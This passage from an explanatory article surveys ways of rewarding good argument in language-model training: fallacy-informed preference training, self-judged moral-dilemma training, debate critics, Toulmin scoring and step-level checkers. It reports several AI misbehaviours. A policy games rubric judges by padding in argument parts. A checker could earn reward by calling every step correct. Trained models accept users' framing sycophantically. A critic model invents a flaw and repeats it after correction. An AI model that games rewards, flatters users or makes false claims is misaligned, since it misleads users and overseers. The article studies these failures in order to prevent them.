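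A blanket penalty takes less work but is riskier. With the reward model that gives 1 point for cogency and 2 for vividness, subtracting exactly 2 points from vivid answers would put both sound answers ahead of both faulty ones. But if the correction overshot, as length regression did in FsfairX, the bonus of 2 could become a penalty of 1. The vivid sound answer would lose to the plain sound one 73% of the time and only tie with the plain faulty one. Penalizing all examples would do further harm, because a good argument from the experience of many cities consists of examples.

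Edits to a finished reward model have the same limitation, because removing a direction for vividness takes about as much from the girl and the ball as from an equally vivid candle. For the model to learn to tell the answers' reasoning apart, the training labels have to depend on the reasoning while vividness stays the same. The method of Srivastava and colleagues comes closest, because it makes an answer worse in one chosen quality. If that quality is sufficiency, a language model could turn the vivid sound answer into something like this:

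> Picture a girl chasing a ball into the road in Millbrook, a year after the town lowered its speed limit from 30 to 20 mph. The driver stopped in time, and she picked up the ball. Lower limits stop traffic deaths. The city should lower its limit on residential streets.

Both versions include the girl and the ball, so those details can't explain why the original wins. The new version's flaw is that it draws a general law from a single near miss. Creating such a flaw should be easier than finding one in an unfamiliar argument, because the developer knows what the language model was told to break. Someone still has to check that the rewrite broke nothing else. This one also cut the number of figures from five to two, so the developer would have to make the counts match.

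## Rewarding the quality of the reasoning directly

Researchers have also tried to reward good reasoning itself, because making a reward model ignore surface features doesn't make it better at judging arguments. This approach has reduced fallacies in short arguments and helped automated judges reject wrong answers to coding problems and puzzles. In the experiment closest to everyday argument, however, the reward made a model more decisive without improving its judgment.

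### Training against named fallacies

*A Logical Fallacy-Informed Framework for Argument Generation* (Mouchel, Paul and colleagues, 2024) was an early attempt, with models that are now old, that used pairs in which one argument contained a deliberate fallacy. It started with 1,968 arguments of 5 to 20 words, each for or against a position. ChatGPT wrote four fallacious versions of each one, following a definition and examples of one of 13 fallacy types. The mix of types came from a collection of real examples, in which faulty generalization was the most common at 18%. This produced 7,872 pairs, with the original argument marked as the winner.

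Ordinary preference training teaches a model only that the original won. Fallacy-informed preference optimization, or FIPO, also trains the model to name the fallacy. For each pair, it adds this penalty to the usual one:

−w₀ log P(no fallacy | original) − wₖ log P(fallacy k | fallacious version)

Each P is the probability that the model gives to the correct label. The weight wₖ is the share of fallacy k in the training data, and w₀ is the smallest of those shares. Faulty generalizations have the largest share, 18%, so failing to recognize one carries the largest penalty. If the model gives that label a probability of 50%, the penalty is 0.18 × 0.69, or about 0.12. For a fallacy that makes up 5% of the data, the same uncertainty gives a penalty of about 0.03.

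GPT-4 then checked the trained models' arguments for fallacies. The table shows the results for Llama 2 on 400 arguments about topics similar to those in training and 100 about topics from another debate collection.

| Training | Any fallacy | Faulty generalization | Appeal to emotion | Any, new topics | Faulty generalization, new topics | Appeal to emotion, new topics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
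| Imitation of the original arguments | 34.5% | 27.5% | 1.0% | 58% | 17% | 7% |
| Reinforcement learning with a reward model | 26.0% | 17.5% | 0.8% | 52% | 17% | 13% |
| Preference training without the added penalty | 28.0% | 19.3% | 1.8% | 63% | 24% | 13% |
| FIPO | 17.0% | 7.0% | 2.5% | 45% | 18% | 12% |

FIPO removed three quarters of the faulty generalizations on familiar topics but none on new topics, where it did reduce other fallacies. Appeals to emotion became more common in both tests, rising from 4 to 10 arguments on familiar topics and from 7 to 12 on new ones. These numbers are small, but a model trained against one fault may be replacing it with another, much as correcting a reward model for length can strengthen its effect on confidence.

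Faulty generalization was the most common fallacy after every kind of training on familiar topics. Mouchel and colleagues think ordinary preference training failed to remove it because the models never explicitly learned about types of fallacy. The data may also have contributed, because a 20-word argument has little room for a second example. The original arguments may contain the same fallacy, since a model that only imitated them made faulty generalizations 27.5% of the time. In some pairs, the preferred argument may therefore have been a faulty generalization itself.

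The measurements also depend on GPT-4, which often labeled an argument a faulty generalization when the researchers called it false causality. Crowd workers endorsed 95.5% of its verdicts by majority vote, but they saw each verdict before judging it. Prompting, a much simpler method than training, also worked fairly well. Without further training, Llama 2 produced fallacies in 55% of its arguments on 100 topics, and in 21% when the prompt defined fallacies, gave two examples and told the model to avoid them.

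### Fifty-six verdicts on eight arguments

A developer can also have a judge decide which argument is better overall and use its verdicts as the reward. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet, Google DeepMind, 2026) did this with moral dilemmas, on the premise that a model that argues well is more likely to make good judgments.

The dilemmas came from four novels, including *Les Misérables* and *Moby-Dick*. A larger model extracted each one and translated its two competing duties into logic. A solver, a program that determines whether logical statements can all be true together, then kept the 156 of 185 dilemmas in which either duty could be fulfilled but not both. Each dilemma was paired with five ethical frameworks, such as utilitarianism and care ethics, and the policy had to argue from the framework it was given.

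The policy was a small Gemma 4 model, and it also served as the judge. Training repeated these steps for each prompt:

1. The policy wrote eight arguments.
2. The judge compared all 28 pairs in both orders, which makes 56 judgments. Its instructions were to consider 15 criteria from the survey by Wachsmuth and colleagues, including whether the premises are sufficient and whether the argument answers likely objections.
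3. The judge gave separate verdicts on logic, rhetoric, contribution to resolving the issue, and overall quality. Only the overall verdict affected the reward. If it changed when the arguments swapped places, the pair counted as a tie.
4. An algorithm estimated each argument's strength from the results and subtracted a penalty for length.

The estimate used a version of the Bradley-Terry formula that allows ties. If the strengths of two arguments are a and b, then

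P(A beats B) = eᵃ / (eᵃ + νeᵇ)

where ν is greater than 1. At ν = 2, for example, two equally strong arguments would each win a third of the time and tie a third of the time. The length penalty took 0.30 points from an argument for every standard deviation by which it was longer than the average of its group. If all eight arguments grew together, none lost anything, and the average answer did grow, from 780 words to 1,078.

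One of the 15 criteria was whether the argument makes a successful emotional appeal. The overall verdict combined emotional appeal with cogency, so a judge that followed its instructions perfectly could still prefer a moving argument to a more cogent one.

### From "because" to "must"

On its second pass through the dilemmas, the policy used "because" less often than on its first, and also used fewer words that introduce concessions, such as "though" and "even if". It used "must" and "should" more often, by about one standard deviation, or a quarter of one after adjusting for its longer answers. Its sentences became shorter and simpler. In an early answer about executions, the policy wrote that a human being has unconditional worth because it is a rational agent. In a later answer to the same dilemma, it wrote what "we must" do to resolve it.

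A "because" sentence gives a reason for its claim, while a "must" sentence states an obligation that is supposed to follow from what came before. The shift from "because" to "must" doesn't prove that the arguments became worse, since a writer can give reasons without using "because". But the reward helped cause the shift. Among the stylistic features that changed consistently, "must" and similar words had the strongest association with higher reward within a group of eight answers.

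The judge's overall ranking of the policy's answers correlated at 0.94 with its ranking on contribution to resolving the issue, 0.68 with logic and 0.53 with rhetoric, which suggests that it was not simply rewarding rhetoric. But contribution to resolving the issue includes answering objections, and the words that usually introduce concessions became rarer in the answers. The judge may have scored answers highly on this quality because their conclusions were firm.

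De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues then tested the policy on three sets of moral questions it hadn't trained on. The last column shows the untrained model's results with four suitable examples in its prompt.

| Measure | Before training | After training | Examples only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes its verdict when the options swap places | 14.3% | 6.6% | 2.1% |
| Gives indirect advice | 25.5% | 6.2% | 0.1% |
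| Sides with whoever tells the story | 45.3% | 44.0% | 26.8% |
| Accepts the user's framing of the problem | 5.2% | 7.5% | 29.0% |
| Picks the right moral for a fable | 56.5% | 53.4% | Not comparable |

The first measure covers only ambiguous dilemmas. The third is how often the model sided with the narrator both times after reading each person's account of the same conflict. A model that does this isn't judging the conflict independently. Training hardly changed this sycophancy, although it halved the number of verdicts that depended on the order of the options.

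Consistency is poor evidence of good judgment, because a model can give the same wrong verdict every time. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues suggest, but didn't test, a reason why a decisive model might also accept more of what users tell it. A policy that earns reward for reaching a verdict needs a premise, and the easiest one to find is in the user's question. If a user asked how to stop a lower speed limit "since it will only cause congestion", such a policy might give firm advice without questioning whether the limit would cause congestion.

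The model had been a reasonable judge of other people's arguments. On 15,000 pairs of arguments rated by crowd workers, its verdict matched theirs 78.5% of the time when it didn't depend on which argument came first. Although training made the model more consistent about moral dilemmas, it became less consistent as a judge. The share of pairs on which it failed to reach a verdict that held in both orders rose from 33.5% before training to 47.3% afterward.

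The experiment used a single small model that judged itself, and a larger or separate judge might have rewarded something else. Each setting had only one training run, and no human raters assessed the policy's arguments. Two variant runs, one with invented dilemmas and one that also trained the policy's hidden reasoning, showed the same greater consistency and somewhat more sycophancy. The measure of framing is rough because the model graded its own answers. A larger Gemma model found the fault in 54.3% of the answers before training and 58.6% afterward. Both graders found the fault more often after training, but they differed on how common it was.

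None of these tests counted anecdotes, but they show that a policy can learn a tone of voice from training even when the judge scores its answers against a list of logical criteria.

### Letting an opponent look for the flaw

A judge that misses a flaw may notice it if a critic points it out. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), one model answered a question and defended its answer, and a critic said whether it agreed and why. A weaker model then judged whether the answer was correct. In the comparison condition, the first model defended its answer without a critic.

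The questions were 976 programming problems and 120 visual puzzles from the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark, all with answers a program can check. The table shows how much the critic improved the judge's macro-F1, a score that gives equal weight to recognizing correct and incorrect answers. The last two columns show how often the judge did some reasoning of its own before reaching a correct verdict.

| Debater and judge | Task | Gain from the critic | Judge checked, no critic | Judge checked, with critic |
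|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 122B and 35B | Code | 14.0 points | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3 Flash | Puzzles | 14.0 points | 88% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.5 | Puzzles | 15.7 points | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss 120B and 20B | Code | 1.4 points | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5 35B and Qwen3 4B | Code | −0.2 points | 67% | 53% |

In the first three pairings, the judges accepted 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points fewer of the wrong answers when a critic took part, and they rejected about as many correct answers as they did without one. The gains in the last two pairings weren't statistically significant.

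One programming problem shows how the critic helped. The task was to build a tree, a branching network of points, in which the sizes of all the branches add up to a requested total. The program set too low a minimum for the totals it would accept. Without a critic, the judge traced the examples in the problem statement, found no mistake and accepted the program. When the critic gave the correct minimum, the judge made its own test case with three points, found that the sizes added up to 5 when the request was for less, and rejected the program.

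This works only if the critic is better than the judge at spotting wrong answers and the judge checks what the critic says. In the gpt-oss pairing, a critic correctly pointed out that a program failed when the input was zero. The judge replied with a table showing a special rule for zero that the program didn't have. Critics make things up too. One skipped a line while tracing a correct program, claimed that the program gave the wrong output, and repeated the claim after the other model pointed out the skipped line.

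The critic's first message accounted for the whole gain, so a developer could save money by leaving out the rebuttals. When Elasky and colleagues replaced the 35B judge in the first pairing with a stronger 122B model, the gain from the critic fell from 14.0 points to 3.3. A simpler prompt for the original judge reduced the gain to 7.3 points. They didn't train any model on the resulting verdicts, and they call it a hypothesis that the method extends to subjects where answers are harder to check.

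A critic of the Millbrook answer could object that a year without a death may be luck if the town averages only one a year. The judge can verify the arithmetic, but it needs the town's records to check the average. Without them, it can only judge whether the objection sounds right. Judges often accept plausible explanations too readily, and they may do the same with plausible objections.

### Scoring an argument part by part

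A judge might grade an argument better if it first had to find each of its parts. In 1958 the philosopher Stephen Toulmin divided arguments into parts according to their function. *GroundWork* (2026) illustrates these parts with an argument for protected bike lanes.

- The claim is the conclusion.
- The grounds are the evidence for it, such as lower injury rates on streets with protected lanes.
- The warrant is the rule that makes the evidence relevant. Here it is that safer infrastructure reduces the risk of crashes. Writers often leave it unstated.
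- The backing supports the warrant.
- The qualifier limits how strong or general the claim is.
- The rebuttal says when the claim may not hold, for instance where a bike lane would block emergency vehicles.

The table applies this to the plain, sound answer about speed limits and the vivid, faulty one. A part gets 2 points if it does its job, 1 if it partly does and 0 if it is missing or fails. The table omits the claim because it is identical in both answers, and the backing because neither answer gives any.

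| Part | Plain sound answer | Points | Vivid faulty answer | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grounds | Stopping distances at both speeds, and the time lost | 2 | One death, then a year without any | 1 |
| Warrant | Cars that stop sooner hit fewer people, and less hard | 2 | What happened in one town will happen everywhere (unstated) | 0 |
| Qualifier | Only "some" collisions and "most" trips | 1 | None | 0 |
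| Rebuttal | Mentions slower trips, but not drivers who ignore the limit | 1 | None | 0 |
| Total | | 6 | | 1 |

The candle and the chalk earn nothing, since they aren't part of the argument. But a policy in training would soon learn to supply the missing parts:

> In Millbrook a van killed a boy outside the bakery, and his mother kept a candle in its window all winter. Then the town lowered its limit to 20 mph, and a year has passed without a death. Streets are much the same everywhere, so a lower limit will probably work here too. Some drivers may ignore it, but the police can fine them.

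This version has a qualifier and answers an objection, each of which could earn 2 points. With 1 point for the grounds and none for the warrant, it gets 5 points to the sound answer's 6. If the judge finds the new warrant convincing and gives it 2 points, the faulty answer wins with 7. A developer could use the lowest score instead of the sum, so that good parts can't make up for a bad one. The sound answer would then get 1, and the new version would get 0 only if the judge sees that its warrant is bad.

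Language models are fairly good at stating missing warrants. *WarrantScore* (2026) describes an earlier study in which two experts accepted 61.7% of the warrants that GPT-4 wrote and 45.5% of those that people wrote. To be accepted, a warrant had to be relevant, not trivial, and necessary for getting from the reason to the claim, but it didn't have to be true. "What happened in Millbrook will happen everywhere" could pass, because the argument depends on it.

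Kim and Yang (2026), in *TRACE*, turned Toulmin's parts into a training reward. A small classifier labels each sentence of a model's written reasoning with one or more of his six parts or with two further labels for a model checking its own thinking. The score is

0.7 × V + 0.3 × C

V averages how well each sentence's labels match a list of permitted combinations. C is ½ × ((good moves − bad moves) / all moves + 1), where a move is the step from one sentence to the next. Going from evidence to a claim is a good move, and going from one expression of doubt to another is a bad move.

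They trained a small model on grade-school math problems twice, once with this score as part of the reward and once without it. Both versions were rewarded for correct answers and for writing at length. Math accuracy rose from 74.8% before training to 77.9% without the score and 84.7% with it. Accuracy on science questions rose from 55.8% to 57.9% without the score and 59.9% with it. The reward for correct answers counted double and came from an answer key, so these gains don't show what the score would do for arguments that have no key.

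The score rates the plain, faulty answer about Millbrook above a more careful version of it. The faulty answer has two sentences of evidence followed by two claims. If the classifier labels them correctly, V is 1. If only the move from evidence to claim counts as good, C is 0.67 and the total is 0.90. Suppose the writer changes "shows that lower limits stop traffic deaths" to "suggests that lower limits may reduce traffic deaths". This improves the argument, but a claim with a qualifier gets half marks, so V falls to 0.875 and the total to 0.81. Kim and Yang state that their score measures structure, not factual correctness. The classifier was also least accurate on warrants, which is where the Millbrook argument fails.

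A larger model can judge whether the parts of an argument work, instead of only labeling them. In *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles*, Poole and Jahanbakhsh (2026) had GPT-4o use Toulmin's parts to rate the logic of personal advice from 1 to 5, with instructions to ignore which side the advice took. They used the ratings to evaluate models, not to train them. Agreement between GPT-4o and people had a kappa of 0.21, compared with 0.10 between people. The people agreed so little with each other that this is weak evidence for the judge, although Poole and Jahanbakhsh take it as support. GPT-4o also gave slightly lower ratings to advice that emphasized values such as power and achievement, and they suspect this was partly a reaction to the values themselves rather than to the logic.

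### Checking every step

In mathematics, developers often use a process reward model, which scores each step of a solution instead of the whole. Zheng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *CoLD*, follow the common practice of giving a solution the score of its lowest-scoring step, so several good inferences can't make up for a bad one. Surface features still affect the scores, which rose when the researchers had a language model reword steps at greater length without changing their meaning.

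To correct this, Zheng and colleagues trained a second model to estimate how much of a score came from length and wordiness, then subtracted that estimate. A Llama model wrote 16 solutions to each problem in a set of competition questions, and the researchers used the corrected scores to choose among them. The share of correct choices rose from 44.8% to 49.2%, and the chosen solutions were 44% shorter. A simple penalty for length left accuracy unchanged.

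A model that checks steps can also earn reward without really checking them, by calling every step correct when most of them are. *LeanPRM* (2026), which trains a checker for mathematical proofs in ordinary language, prevents this by multiplying two scores. If a proof contains an error, the checker's reward is the share of correct steps it recognizes times the share of incorrect steps it catches. Suppose a proof has eight correct steps and two incorrect ones. Calling all ten correct earns 1 × 0 = 0, while recognizing seven of the eight correct steps and catching one of the two incorrect ones earns 0.875 × 0.5, or about 0.44.

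Formal logic allows stricter checks, because a program can establish whether a step follows. *Learning to Prove, Not Just to Answer* (2026) gives an example of an error such a program would catch. A model concludes that Alex lacks access because Alex isn't a manager, but even if all managers have access, other people may have it too. In *Learning to Generate Formally Verifiable Step-by-Step Logic Reasoning via Structured Formal Intermediaries* (2026), the model being trained writes each step in a form a prover can check, and earns reward for every step that passes. So far the method covers only problems in first-order logic, the standard formal language for statements about "all" and "some".

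Validity alone is too easy to achieve, since a model can keep repeating a premise without making an invalid step. *Rewarding Novel Deductions* (2026) therefore uses a solver to reward steps that establish something new and to penalize steps that add nothing or contradict what came before. *Dissecting Logical Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) addresses the same problem by also checking whether later steps use each step's conclusion.

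A formal checker takes the premises as given. The solver that De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues used could confirm that two duties in a novel conflicted, but it checked a translation of the story, not the story itself, and it couldn't tell which duty mattered more. The Millbrook argument has the same problem when someone translates it into logic:

1. Traffic deaths stopped in Millbrook after it lowered its speed limit.
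2. If traffic deaths stop in one town after it lowers its limit, then lower limits stop traffic deaths.
3. Therefore, lower limits stop traffic deaths.

The argument is valid because its third line follows from the first two. The sound answer about stopping distances is also valid once someone adds its missing premises, so a reward for validity would score both the same.

The translation may still help, because it makes the assumption in the second line explicit. A judge that overlooks this assumption in a story about a bakery may notice it when it stands alone as a sentence. To reject it, the judge still has to know that two years of evidence from one town is too little, which can't be derived from the rules of logic.
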